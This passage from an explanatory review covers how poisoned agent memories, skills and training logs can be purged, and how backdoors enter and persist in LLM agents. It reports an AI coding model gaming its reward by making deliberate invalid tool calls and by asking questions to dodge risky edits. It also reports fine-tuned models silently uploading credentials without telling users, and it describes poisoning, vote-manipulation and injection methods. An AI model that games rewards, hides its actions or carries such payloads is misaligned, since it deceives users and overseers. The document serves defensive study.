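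Research on ordinary corrections suggests that some skills derived from a poisoned record might not need to be withdrawn. Chae and colleagues gave a simulated supply-chain assistant 24 facts, six of them wrong, and had it draw yes-or-no conclusions from them. When they later corrected the wrong facts, only about a quarter of the conclusions derived from those facts needed to change. For example, a conclusion that requires at least one of two facts to be true still holds if one turns out to be false and the other is true.

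They then had a model record only the facts that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, the resulting graph covered about half of all descendants but still reached at least 95% of the wrong ones. It reduced rebuilding by about 44% with almost no loss of accuracy. The choice of arrows mattered, because a random graph with the same number of correct and incorrect arrows reached only about two thirds of the wrong conclusions. Recording the support used about 100,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run and saved only roughly 2,000 to 2,500 on repairs.

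The saving also depends on conclusions having more than one source of support. In a second test, where each answer depended on looking up a chain of facts, nearly every affected answer changed, so the saving was much smaller.

Chae and colleagues argue that MemoRepair's measure of failure is too strict because it counts every descendant that wasn't withdrawn, including those that are still correct. This objection is fair for mistaken facts, since one sound source can be enough to keep a conclusion true. It is a poor guide to malicious code, because a skill can be infected by a single poisoned source. Checking which sources support the skill may miss the payload, which does harm even if the skill doesn't need it to work.

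The same problem affects methods that spare items with independent support, such as the one in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026). That method does have the advantage of rerunning affected tool actions to correct the final answer.

MemLineage takes a milder approach than withdrawal, letting the agent read suspect memories but stopping them from justifying sensitive actions such as payments. In 13 constructed cases where an action drew on both trusted and untrusted material, a rule that blocked the whole action whenever anything untrusted was in view allowed none. Checking the source of each detail, such as a payment's recipient, allowed nine and still blocked every value the attacker had supplied. MemLineage's approach suits notes and documents better than executable skills, whose payload may run as soon as the agent uses them.

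The safer compromise is to use the broad graph to decide which skills to withdraw and finer evidence to decide which to review first. A clean skill can be restored after withdrawal as long as nobody deletes it. In the DeepSeek case, this would mean reviewing 120 skills instead of 64 and returning the clean ones to the library. The extra work matters less than the risk of missing a copy that the agent could keep imitating.

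## How deleted skills are rebuilt from leftovers

After withdrawing a poisoned skill, an operator may find the agent using it again a week later. In the running example, the company removes the build skill from the library but keeps the log of the original repair because investigators need it. When a build next fails, the agent searches its old logs, finds the repair that worked for a similar problem, repeats the download and saves the procedure as a new skill, all without further action by the attacker. MemoRepair's procedure would withdraw the log too, but this works only if the provenance records cover the log and the agent has no other way to read it.

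Several kinds of leftover can be enough to rebuild a skill:

- A transcript shows the steps the agent took when it used the skill.
- A cached file may contain some or all of the skill's code.
- A tool description gives the skill's name, inputs and outputs, and a coding agent can write a new program to match.
- A registry draft is an unfinished entry in the list of tools the agent can call, which the agent can complete.
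- The agent's working context still contains the skill's text if the agent loaded it earlier in the session.

Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVION*, compare deleting a skill with uninstalling a phone app. Zhang, Ying and colleagues (2016), in *Life after App Uninstallation*, made the first systematic study of the data that Android apps leave behind. As Shan and colleagues summarise that work, later apps could use the leftover files, databases and system records to steal credentials or gain extra privileges. In both cases, the visible entry disappears but the material behind it remains accessible. The problem is harder with agents, because leftover phone data is harmless until someone writes a program to exploit it, whereas an agent can write the program itself and may need only a description of the skill.

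Transcripts alone can reveal much about a deleted skill. In *Agent Skills Matter*, Geng, He and colleagues (2026) ran agents on the same tasks with and without a hidden skill, then had a model infer the skill from differences between the transcripts. Agents using the reconstructed skill succeeded 6.88 percentage points more often, on average, than agents with no skill. The researchers chose tasks that would expose the skill while it was still active, so an ordinary archive of transcripts would probably reveal less. But a malicious skill may still do harm if only one of its steps is recovered, such as the download in the build procedure.

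### Rebuilding in 88 constructed cases

Shan and colleagues built a benchmark of 160 cases: 88 attacks, 64 ordinary tasks and 8 harmless tasks that closely resemble attacks. In each attack, a skill's entry had been deleted but traces of the skill remained elsewhere. An attack counted as successful only if it had a concrete effect, such as a saved program, a new registry entry or a simulated call to an outside service. Reading or discussing the old skill did not count.

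Without a defence, all 88 attacks succeeded. The researchers had designed each case to include a workable route from the leftovers to the effect, so the 100% success rate does not measure how often deployed agents rebuild deleted skills.

Their defence, OBLIVION, first erases traces of the skill from six kinds of store: the skill registry, the memory database, files, transcripts, tool descriptions and a placeholder for behaviour controls. If it can't prepare the deletion in one store, it rolls back the preparations in the others. A guard then deals with anything the erasure missed. It lets the agent read and summarise old material, but labels whatever comes from the revoked skill and carries the label through later steps. It intervenes only when labelled material is about to become persistent or callable, for example when the agent tries to save it as a program or register it as a tool.

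With OBLIVION, 10 of the 88 attacks succeeded. All 64 ordinary tasks still passed, and the guard blocked no harmless ones.

The figure of 10 probably overstates the protection. The guard can block an action or let it proceed and log a warning. The published rates work out to about 13 blocked cases and 73 with warnings, so at least 65 of the 78 failed attacks were not blocked. Erasure could explain some of these. But an earlier version of the guard also blocked about 13 cases and stopped only 22 attacks, so the improvement came with more warnings and no more blocks. The benchmark therefore seems to have counted many warnings as successful defences. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that warnings are not evidence of enforcement in a live system. If only the blocks had counted, as many as 75 attacks might have succeeded.

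Blocking more would interfere with legitimate work. On 128 harmless tasks that resembled skill restoration, 84.4% of a DeepSeek model's responses passed without a defence. OBLIVION lowered this to 74.2%, and a stricter combination of erasure and blocking to 18.8%.

They compared OBLIVION with their own versions of three existing defences. StruQ separates trusted instructions from untrusted text, Task Shield checks whether each action serves the user's goal, and ClawGuard inspects tool calls and registry changes before they take effect.

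| Defence | Successful attacks, of 88 | Ordinary tasks passed, of 64 | Harmless lookalikes passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 64 | 84.4% |
| StruQ | 88 | 0 | 81.3% |
| Task Shield | 0 | 0 | 80.6% |
| ClawGuard | 40 | 64 | 78.5% |
| OBLIVION | 10 | 64 | 74.2% |

Two defences failed every ordinary task but passed about four fifths of the lookalikes, which should have been harder. This odd result may mean that the simplified versions do not represent the original systems well. The ranking also changed in a separate test of 30 attacks based on published research. ClawGuard stopped all 30 and passed nine of ten ordinary tasks, while OBLIVION let six attacks through and passed all ten. An operator dealing with a known payload might well prefer ClawGuard's result.

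### Copies that deletion misses

Erasing every trace is harder in real memory software than in a benchmark whose designers know where the traces are. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems on 135 requests to forget personal information in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*. To pass, a system had to remove the information, keep unrelated memories, remain able to learn similar facts and resist simple attempts at extraction. No system passed on more than 1.5% of the requests. This standard is strict, but the failures were serious. Systems either left the information easy to extract or deleted far more than the user had asked.

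Deletion can create a new copy of the deleted text. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, found that the memory tool Mem0 writes the text of a deleted memory into a history table. In one test, Mem0 deleted 20 memories on request, but six secrets remained in that table.

The researchers' own system, Linera, does not need to find the copies. It encrypts each item with a key that depends on the keys of everything the item was made from. Destroying the source's key makes all its descendants unreadable, including those in backups. The researchers planted 71 secrets and gave a simulated attacker every file and the current keys. The attacker recovered 70 secrets after ordinary deletion and none with Linera.

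The drawback is that Linera treats everything the model had in view as a source. If an operator forgets a random share $p$ of the sources, an item made from $f$ of them survives with probability of about

$$(1-p)^f$$

When the model summarised whole conversations and also read older summaries, each item averaged about 180 sources, and forgetting 1% of the sources erased 73% of the items. When it worked from four conversation turns at a time, the loss was only 3.8%. In both cases, rewriting the lost items from surviving material restored the quality of the agent's answers. However, Linera can't remove text that a running agent has already loaded.

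### Rewinding a live session

Deleting a stored record during a live session doesn't change the answers, summaries and plans that the payload has already shaped. It also doesn't change the key-value cache, which holds intermediate calculations the model saves to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation at every step.

Yao and colleagues tried deleting only the target information from the cache. It still leaked in 13%, 63% and 93% of episodes on their three test suites, because the model had computed the later parts of the cache while that information was still in its context. The deletion also made the agent's actions differ more from those of a never-exposed agent than they did when nothing was deleted.

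Selective replay, the exact method they developed, relies on each state following from the one before. Let $R_t$ be the agent's state after step $t$, $o_t$ the input at that step, and $F$ the combined operation of the model and its software:

$$R_t = F(R_{t-1}, o_t)$$

If the payload arrives at step $\tau$, the procedure is:

1. Use the provenance records to find $\tau$.
2. Restore the state $R_{\tau-1}$, which for the cache means cutting off everything added from step $\tau$ onwards.
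3. Remove the payload from $o_\tau$, then process that input and all later ones in order, so that the agent writes new summaries and plans.

The result is exact because the exposed agent and its never-exposed twin received the same inputs before step $\tau$, so the restored state matches the twin's state at that point. Applying the same operation to the same inputs then keeps their states identical at every later step. The proof assumes that $F$ is repeatable, that the later inputs would have been the same without the payload, and that the agent has made no permanent changes outside the session.

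Yao and colleagues audited nine baselines, eight of which appear below with selective replay. The difference score compares the agent's actions with those of an agent that was never exposed, and a score of zero means they match.

| Method | Episodes with a leak | Difference score | Tokens recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86–100% | 0.37 | 36 |
| Delete the memory record | 86–100% | 0.37 | 36 |
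| Tell the agent to forget | 0–72% | 0.39 | 55 |
| Remove the source text only | 39–94% | 0.33 | 200 |
| Remove the source and its descendants | 0% | 0.22 | 36 |
| Redact the wording everywhere and rebuild | 0% | 0.39 | 220 |
| Full reset: rerun the whole session | 0% | 0 | 1,235 |
| Full reset with ordinary caching | 0% | 0 | 202 |
| Selective replay | 0% | 0 | 133 |

Redaction produced no leaks, but in the test with the revoked provider preference, the agent still avoided the excluded provider every time after redaction. It had paraphrased the preference in its own notes, so removing the original wording did not remove the meaning. When the researchers added the provider's name to the list of forbidden words, the avoidance rate fell to 35%, close to the 32% for an agent never exposed to the preference, but an operator would need to know every such word in advance.

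The ninth baseline controls where untrusted information can go, much as OBLIVION's guard does. It kept the information out of sensitive tool inputs, but the information still leaked through free text in 92–100% of episodes. Adding replay brought the leaks to zero.

Selective replay uses 9.3 times fewer tokens than a full reset, but ordinary caching alone provides most of that saving by letting a full reset skip the unchanged start of the session. Replay still uses fewer tokens than a cached reset (133 against 202), but this advantage depends on knowing which later turns are unrelated to the target. In these tests, half were unrelated, and the researchers specified which ones. If every later turn depends on the target, the two methods use the same number of tokens.

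When the target arrives matters more. Replay used 91% as many resources as an uncached full reset when the target arrived early in a session, and 14% when it arrived late. The method therefore suits a payload caught within the same session. In the running example, the company would have to rerun a month of work.

### Inputs and actions that replay can't undo

Exact replay needs a model that gives the same output for the same input, and hosted models often don't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that outputs can vary even when the model always picks its most probable next token. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), two small models gave repeatable outputs when the server handled one request at a time, but with other traffic on the server, outputs varied in 4 of 12 test conditions. The model-serving software SGLang has a repeatable mode, which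 slows it by about 34% on average, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

A purge may not need this much precision. If the replay never reads the payload, its results may vary randomly, but each is one a clean agent could have produced.

The recorded inputs are a greater concern because some may carry the payload. If the agent recommends the attacker's server and the developer's approval repeats the address, replaying that approval puts the address back into the session. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover human replies that would have been different without the target.

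Recovery software designed for ordinary mistakes can also reintroduce a payload. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent and its environment together, then gives the agent a summary of lessons from the abandoned attempt. That helps after a coding error, but after a prompt injection the summary could contain the attacker's instruction.

Replay can also repeat actions that have already affected the outside world. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that pays someone $500, crashes and restarts from a point before the payment. It sends the payment again with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a separate transaction. In the paper's simulations, all ten restored agents repeated an action this way, compared with none of ten that were not restored. A malicious payee could cause the crash on purpose.

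Restoring an agent can also bring back a single-use approval that it has already used. Both attempts to reuse an approval succeeded when the server kept no record of used approvals, but a server that kept a record rejected them.

Selective replay simulates consequential actions instead of repeating them, but it can't reverse the originals. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found the same limit in several recovery systems, whose operators still had to reconcile effects already released to outside services.

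### Why exact removal is harder for weights

Selective replay works because the software has recorded the session's inputs, the model's weights stay fixed, and rerunning a short session takes little compute. Training can in principle be replayed too. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a replay of additional training on a model with about 2.8 billion weights that left out a random 5% of the examples. The resulting model matched one from a reference run without those examples in every stored value.

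This was possible only because the original run had recorded the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates, and had kept a copy of the model from before the first unwanted example. Without such records, an operator can't reconstruct the original steps exactly. The original run also used a single GPU in a tightly controlled software environment.

Even with them, replay may save very little. A poisoned page enters a session at one identifiable step, but training software usually shuffles its examples. If $m$ poisoned examples fall at random positions in a single pass through the data, the expected share of training to repeat is about

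$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

The figure is 50% for one example and about 95% for 20. In the 2.8-billion-weight test, the replay took 3,136 seconds and the original training took 3,183.

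## How interaction logs carry an attack into model weights

In the running example, the company trained an adapter on its coding agent's successful trajectories, one of which contained the poisoned repair. A single example would probably teach the model very little. But the danger grows if many agents open the same page, because each successful repair adds another example of the malicious download to the training data.

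Developers turn an agent's use into training data in four main ways:

| Route | What an attacker can influence | What stands in the way | What the model may learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates successful trajectories | Web pages, tool results or trajectories from outside suppliers | A check that the task succeeded | To repeat the malicious action in similar situations |
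| Preference training, where the model learns to favour answers that users rated highly | Prompts and ratings | Everyone else's ratings | To prefer a false claim or an unsafe habit |
| Reinforcement learning from live use, where users' reactions become rewards | Requests and what the user does next | The number of other users, and tests before release | Whatever raises the reward |
| Distillation, where a student model imitates a teacher model | What the teacher reads while it works | Models that grade the teacher's trajectories | To obey an instruction that the teacher obeyed |

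*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), sorts attackers by whether they can alter training data, edit weights, publish adapters or upload data to a fine-tuning service. An attacker who works through interaction logs may need very little access, only the ability to publish a web page or vote on answers.

### Three places to plant a backdoor

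Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three points at which an attacker could interfere with an agent's training:

1. **Fine-tuning data.** The attacker supplies trajectories, some of which pair a trigger with a malicious action.
2. **Base model.** The attacker publishes a model that already has a backdoor, and a developer fine-tunes it on clean data.
3. **Collection environment.** The attacker controls only a tool or web page. A teacher agent reads an injected instruction there and obeys it, and the developer trains a student on the resulting trajectory.

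The experiments used two benchmarks, τ-Bench, where agents handle customer-service requests with software tools, and WebArena, where they carry out tasks on websites. The malicious action sent private information to an outside server. Attack success is the share of tasks in which the agent did this when the trigger was present.

| Point of attack | Benchmark | Poisoned examples | Attack success |
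|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | τ-Bench | 100 (2.5%) | 97.1% |
| Fine-tuning data | WebArena | 454 (1%) | 99.1% |
| Base model | τ-Bench | 50% of the attacker's data, none of the developer's | Above 90% |
| Base model | WebArena | 25% of the attacker's data, none of the developer's | 100% |
| Collection environment | τ-Bench | 200 (5%) | 100% |
| Collection environment | WebArena | 1,242 (2.3%) | 91.7% |

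On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned examples had no effect and 80 produced the malicious action in about 1% of tasks, but 100 produced it in nearly all of them. Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 47% of the time against a model with 3 billion weights and over 99% of the time against models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

Models fine-tuned on poisoned data completed about as many tasks as models fine-tuned on clean data, so task completion rates didn't reveal the attack. In the environment attack, the student's completion rate rose from 22.6% to 43.8% on τ-Bench and from 0.6% to 16.3% on WebArena. These gains are relative to the student before any fine-tuning, so they don't rule out that the poison reduced performance. But a developer would see a much better agent and have little reason to investigate.

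The environment attack is close to ordinary prompt injection, because the injected instruction was also the trigger in the final test. Before fine-tuning, the students followed this instruction in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks. Fine-tuning made them far more likely to follow it. Some of the increase may have come from better tool use in general, since the web student could hardly complete any task before fine-tuning. A student fine-tuned on clean trajectories would have been a better comparison.

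Boisvert and colleagues also tried several defences. They screened the training data with four models designed to spot harmful content, and none caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned examples. One of them, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, flagged 51.8% of the clean τ-Bench data, apparently because customer-service records contain addresses and card details. AprielGuard did better against the environment attack on WebArena. It caught 69.3% of the poisoned examples and flagged no clean ones, but that would still leave nearly 400 poisoned examples in the training set.

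Two monitors that checked the agent's inputs and actions as it worked did little against the environment attack. For backdoored base models, a method that looks for unusual activity linked to changes in the weights flagged every malicious task, but also 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all harmless WebArena tasks. The researchers attribute these false alarms to a mismatch between the clean data used to calibrate the method and the agent's work.

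### Why successful tasks can carry the payload

Developers usually filter out failed trajectories because they make poor examples. But like Voyager's check on new programs, this filter normally tests only the result, so a trajectory that repairs a build and also downloads the attacker's program would pass.

Suppose a share $p$ of the collected trajectories contains the payload. If these succeed at rate $s_1$ and the others succeed at rate $s_0$, the poisoned share after filtering is

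$$p' = \frac{p s_1}{p s_1 + (1-p)s_0}$$

If the payload doesn't affect success, poisoned and clean trajectories succeed at the same rate, and the filter leaves the poisoned share unchanged. If the poisoned page also contains useful advice, the filter can increase that share. Suppose 0.1% of trajectories are poisoned, and agents succeed 80% of the time with the page's help but only 40% of the time otherwise. Filtering then doubles the poisoned share to about 0.2%.

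A success filter is more useful against a payload that disrupts the task. Boisvert and colleagues also trained web agents to go to an attacker's website when they encountered the trigger. Those agents completed only 5% of their tasks, so a success filter would remove most of the recordings. An attacker who wants the payload to reach the weights therefore has good reason to let the agent finish its task.

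In the WebArena environment attack, poisoned trajectories passed a more elaborate filter, in which one model inferred a goal from the teacher's actions and another kept only trajectories that made sense for that goal. The τ-Bench test of direct poisoning is weaker evidence about filters because the researchers added the malicious actions after selecting successful trajectories.

A model can also learn not to report what it has done. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) took ordinary coding conversations and added a command that uploaded the user's credentials, leaving the agent's replies unchanged. Models fine-tuned on these conversations ran the command on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never mentioned it to the user. The original model, given the same command and its result, mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. A user who rates the fine-tuned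 agent by its replies would therefore have no reason to mark it down for the upload.

### Changing a model with votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can exploit ratings, which seem safer than trajectories because someone who can only vote doesn't write the answer the model learns from. The attacker's prompt makes the model give either an accurate answer or a false one, with roughly equal probability, and the attacker upvotes the false answer. The even odds matter because the attacker can't upvote an answer the model never gives, and training changes little if the model already gives that answer every time.

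A simulation of the attack on Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, used 2,000 ratings, 200 of them malicious. In multiple-choice questions about invented entities, the model then chose the false answer up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before the attack. Its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed.

The attack was much less effective when the model had to write its own answers. Even with 2,000 malicious ratings in a set of 5,000, the model still gave its original answers about invented entities and financial news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, only 16% of its answers were false. Under DPO, an alternative training method, the multiple-choice effect was 11%, compared with 65% in the main experiment.

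Insecure code was an exception. With 200 malicious ratings, the model switched off a certificate check in 60% of the programs it wrote, the same check that Roesner and Kohno's self-improving agents learned to disable. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a behavior the model already knows than to replace a fact. If so, coding agents are more exposed than the results on false facts imply, because a payload is often an ordinary action in the wrong place.

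A provider could limit how many votes count from each account, which would at least force the attacker to use more accounts.

### A product that retrains every few hours

Cursor, which makes software for programmers, trains its Composer model on live use with reinforcement learning. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours.

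In a comparison with users, the method increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times by 10.3%. These are sensible measures of quality, but a malicious download that nobody notices also stays in the code and prompts no complaints, so it would be scored as a success under a reward based on such measures.

Filtering out bad examples can also reinforce the behavior it was meant to remove. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples couldn't lower its reward. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions, and Cursor changed the reward to stop this.

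Jackson and colleagues discuss rewards that the model exploited by itself, not users who try to influence it. A single attacker might have little effect on any one update, since the method needs large batches of interactions to make progress. Frequent updates would still complicate a purge. If a payload went unnoticed for a month, as in the running example, a product on this schedule could have gone through about 140 versions.

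### The number of poisoned examples and their share

A large volume of clean data may not stop a few poisoned examples from affecting a model. The main evidence comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, adding documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

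Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Hillel and colleagues saw the same pattern in ratings about false financial news. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false answer 73% of the time, compared with 34% without malicious ratings.

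A possible explanation is that the model needs a certain number of training steps on the poisoned behaviour to learn it. Clean examples on other subjects add steps but don't teach the model to act differently when the trigger appears.

Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 isn't a general threshold. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading ones. Two later studies looked at harmful actions by agents. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the poisoned and clean data separately in 161 training runs. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues put poisoned documents in the text used to train a model from scratch, then trained it to operate a computer through typed commands.

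| Study | Behaviour | Little or no effect | Clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Produce gibberish | 100 documents | 250 documents |
| Boisvert and colleagues, τ-Bench | Send out customer data | 40 examples | 100 examples |
| Boisvert and colleagues, WebArena | Send out the user's goal | Fewer than 225 examples | 454 examples |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Upload credentials | Fewer than 750 examples | About 1,000 examples, in many runs |
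| Hu and colleagues, rare trigger | Download and run a program | 2,500 documents (1.4% success) | About 500,000 documents (20% success) |

Hu and colleagues did one training run at each poisoning level and counted a success if any of 32 attempts triggered the action. They kept the total amount of text fixed, so the number and share of poisoned documents fell together. The experiment can't separate their effects, but it shows that ten times Souly and colleagues' 250 documents may achieve very little with a harder payload. The trigger also mattered, since the same 0.1% share of poisoned text gave 92.7% success when they used ordinary file paths instead of a rare string.

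SilentCall is better evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters. With fewer than 750, models never learned the backdoor, even when poisoned examples made up 49% of the data. However, the amount of clean data varied only about fourfold. Clean examples also helped to hide the backdoor. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also ran the malicious command without the trigger, which would make them easier to catch.

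In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), the attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples were poisoned, even when their number stayed the same. A developer who tests only randomly selected examples could badly underestimate an attacker who chooses them carefully.

### When clean data strengthens the attack

Adding clean data can sometimes make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for bird names, all from a user with the same first name and all answered with old-fashioned bird names. When that user later asked about other subjects, the model answered like someone from the 19th century at most 10% of the time. When they added 20,000 requests from other users to the training data, answered with modern bird names, the rate rose to 71.9% for the first user and stayed low for everyone else.

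In the original data, the old-fashioned style could have been connected with either the user's name or the subject of birds. The clean examples ruled out birds. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple statistical model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ are how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. More clean data of the same kind makes the last term smaller and $L$ larger, but $L$ can never exceed $1/(1+c/n_p)$, a limit that rises with the number of poisoned examples.

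With the illustrative constants $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76. With only 200 poisoned examples, adding the same clean examples raises it to 0.12.

Successful logs from the same coding agent are closely matched data, so they could have this effect. But unrelated data usually weakened the backdoor, and even similar data did so once it diluted the poisoned data very heavily. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier work on preference training in which a backdoor failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned.

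The share of poisoned training data still affects how much a model's general quality suffers. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted training text without trying to create a backdoor. The model's errors on clean text increased roughly as a power of the corrupted share. Adding clean data can therefore protect a model's general quality without protecting it from a backdoor.

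### Two hundred poisoned trajectories

Suppose the company in the running example finds that 200 of its training trajectories contain the malicious download. It could train on 200,000 trajectories, or add clean ones to bring the total to 2 million. The training software processes examples in small groups called batches, with 32 examples in each.

| | 200,000 trajectories | 2 million trajectories |
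|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Batches in one pass through the data | 6,250 | 62,500 |
| Batches with a poisoned trajectory | About 200 | About 200 |

The larger set would be much safer if the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned trajectories, but the extra 1.8 million trajectories offer no protection if it depends on their number, because the model still learns from the malicious download about 200 times. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning results support the view that the number matters, but their largest set had about 100,000 clean examples, so applying the results to 2 million trajectories is an extrapolation. It is also uncertain whether 200 poisoned trajectories would be enough, since that number was more than enough on τ-Bench but too few on WebArena and in SilentCall.

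The company might not be able to add only clean logs. If the attacker's page stays online and the company collects ten times as many trajectories, it should expect about 2,000 poisoned ones. They would still make up 0.1% of the total, but their number would exceed every fine-tuning threshold in the table above.

The company should therefore judge a filter by how many poisoned trajectories it leaves behind. A filter that catches 90% would reduce 200 to 20, fewer than the 40 that had no effect on τ-Bench. If there were 2,000, the same filter would leave 200.

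## Whether further training removes a backdoor

After a model has been trained on poisoned trajectories, the easiest remedy is to keep training it on clean ones. The company in the running example could do this without knowing exactly what triggers the malicious download. It would only need more logs of builds that its agents repaired properly. In experiments, the results have ranged from removing the backdoor completely to leaving it almost intact.

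### Why clean training might overwrite a backdoor

A backdoor depends on weights that the model also uses for ordinary work, so training that changes those weights for another purpose can damage it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, approximate the effect of one clean training step as

$$L_b(\theta') \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b \cdot g_c$$

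Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after the step, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step's size. $L_b$ is the backdoor's loss, which is low when the model reliably runs the payload when the trigger appears. The gradient $g_b$ is the direction in weight space that raises the backdoor's loss fastest, and $g_c$ is the direction that raises the loss on clean data fastest.

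If the product $g_b \cdot g_c$ is negative, learning the clean task weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, the backdoor gets stronger. If it is close to zero, the backdoor barely changes. The product can easily be close to zero when the trigger never appears in the clean data, because those examples don't train the model to respond to the trigger differently.

The product was negative at the start in all three backdoored models that Zhan and colleagues measured, so clean training should at least have started to weaken the backdoors. But the approximation holds for only one training step. As the model fits the clean examples better, $g_c$ shrinks and training overwrites less.

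In other experiments, further training has weakened some backdoors much more than others. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that conventional backdoors lost 50–70% of their effectiveness after fine-tuning on clean examples of the task under attack, then on unrelated tasks. In *MirageBackdoor* (2026), further training on 1,000 clean examples reduced one attack's success by only 1.79% on average, and adding reinforcement learning brought the reduction to 3.63%.

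### Sleeper Agents and a replication

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known negative result, Hubinger and colleagues trained Claude models to repeat a hostile phrase or write insecure code only when a trigger appeared. They then tried supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. None of these removed the backdoors, and adversarial training seemed to make some models better at recognising the trigger.

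*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication with Meta's Llama models, makes it hard to maintain that backdoors generally survive safety training, as many people concluded from this. The researchers trained five models to repeat the hostile phrase, then fine-tuned each on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, on answers written in the style of a pirate. Neither fine-tuning dataset contained the trigger.

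| Backdoored model | After ordinary answers | After pirate-style answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, distilled from reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B, distilled from reasoning, different optimiser | Still active | Gone |
| Llama 70B, not distilled | Still active | Gone |
| Llama 8B, distilled from reasoning | Still active | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B, not distilled | Still active | Still active |

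"Distilled from reasoning" means that the normal answers in the backdoor's training data came from a model that had reasoned first, with the reasoning stripped out. Hubinger and colleagues had found that this made backdoors harder to remove, but here it did the opposite. The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, also affected the result. Training on ordinary answers also removed the backdoors from three more sleeper agents, built by other people, with little loss of ability.

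Training the models to talk like pirates probably worked because the new style applies to every answer, including answers to prompts with the trigger. But it seems only to have suppressed the backdoor, because the hostile phrase came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. Some backdoors also disappeared early in training on ordinary answers and returned as the same training continued, so an operator who stopped and tested before they returned would have wrongly concluded that the model was clean.

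The learning rate also mattered. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took over ten times as many at a third of that rate. High rates also lowered the models' scores on standard tests by a fair amount, though the researchers expect that further training would restore most of the lost ability.

### Software agents after clean training

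Zhan and colleagues ran the test closest to the company's situation. They gave three Qwen coding models a backdoor that uploaded a credentials file when the agent came across a particular comment in code. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 updates on 5,000 successful, clean trajectories, nearly five passes through the data. They followed this with 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for fixing real software bugs.

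The table shows how many of 100 triggered tasks led to the upload.

| Model size | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Supervised fine-tuning therefore removed most of the behaviour, and reinforcement learning left the rest unchanged. In a second test, with the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, the 30-billion-parameter model's count rose from 6 to 12 during reinforcement learning, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

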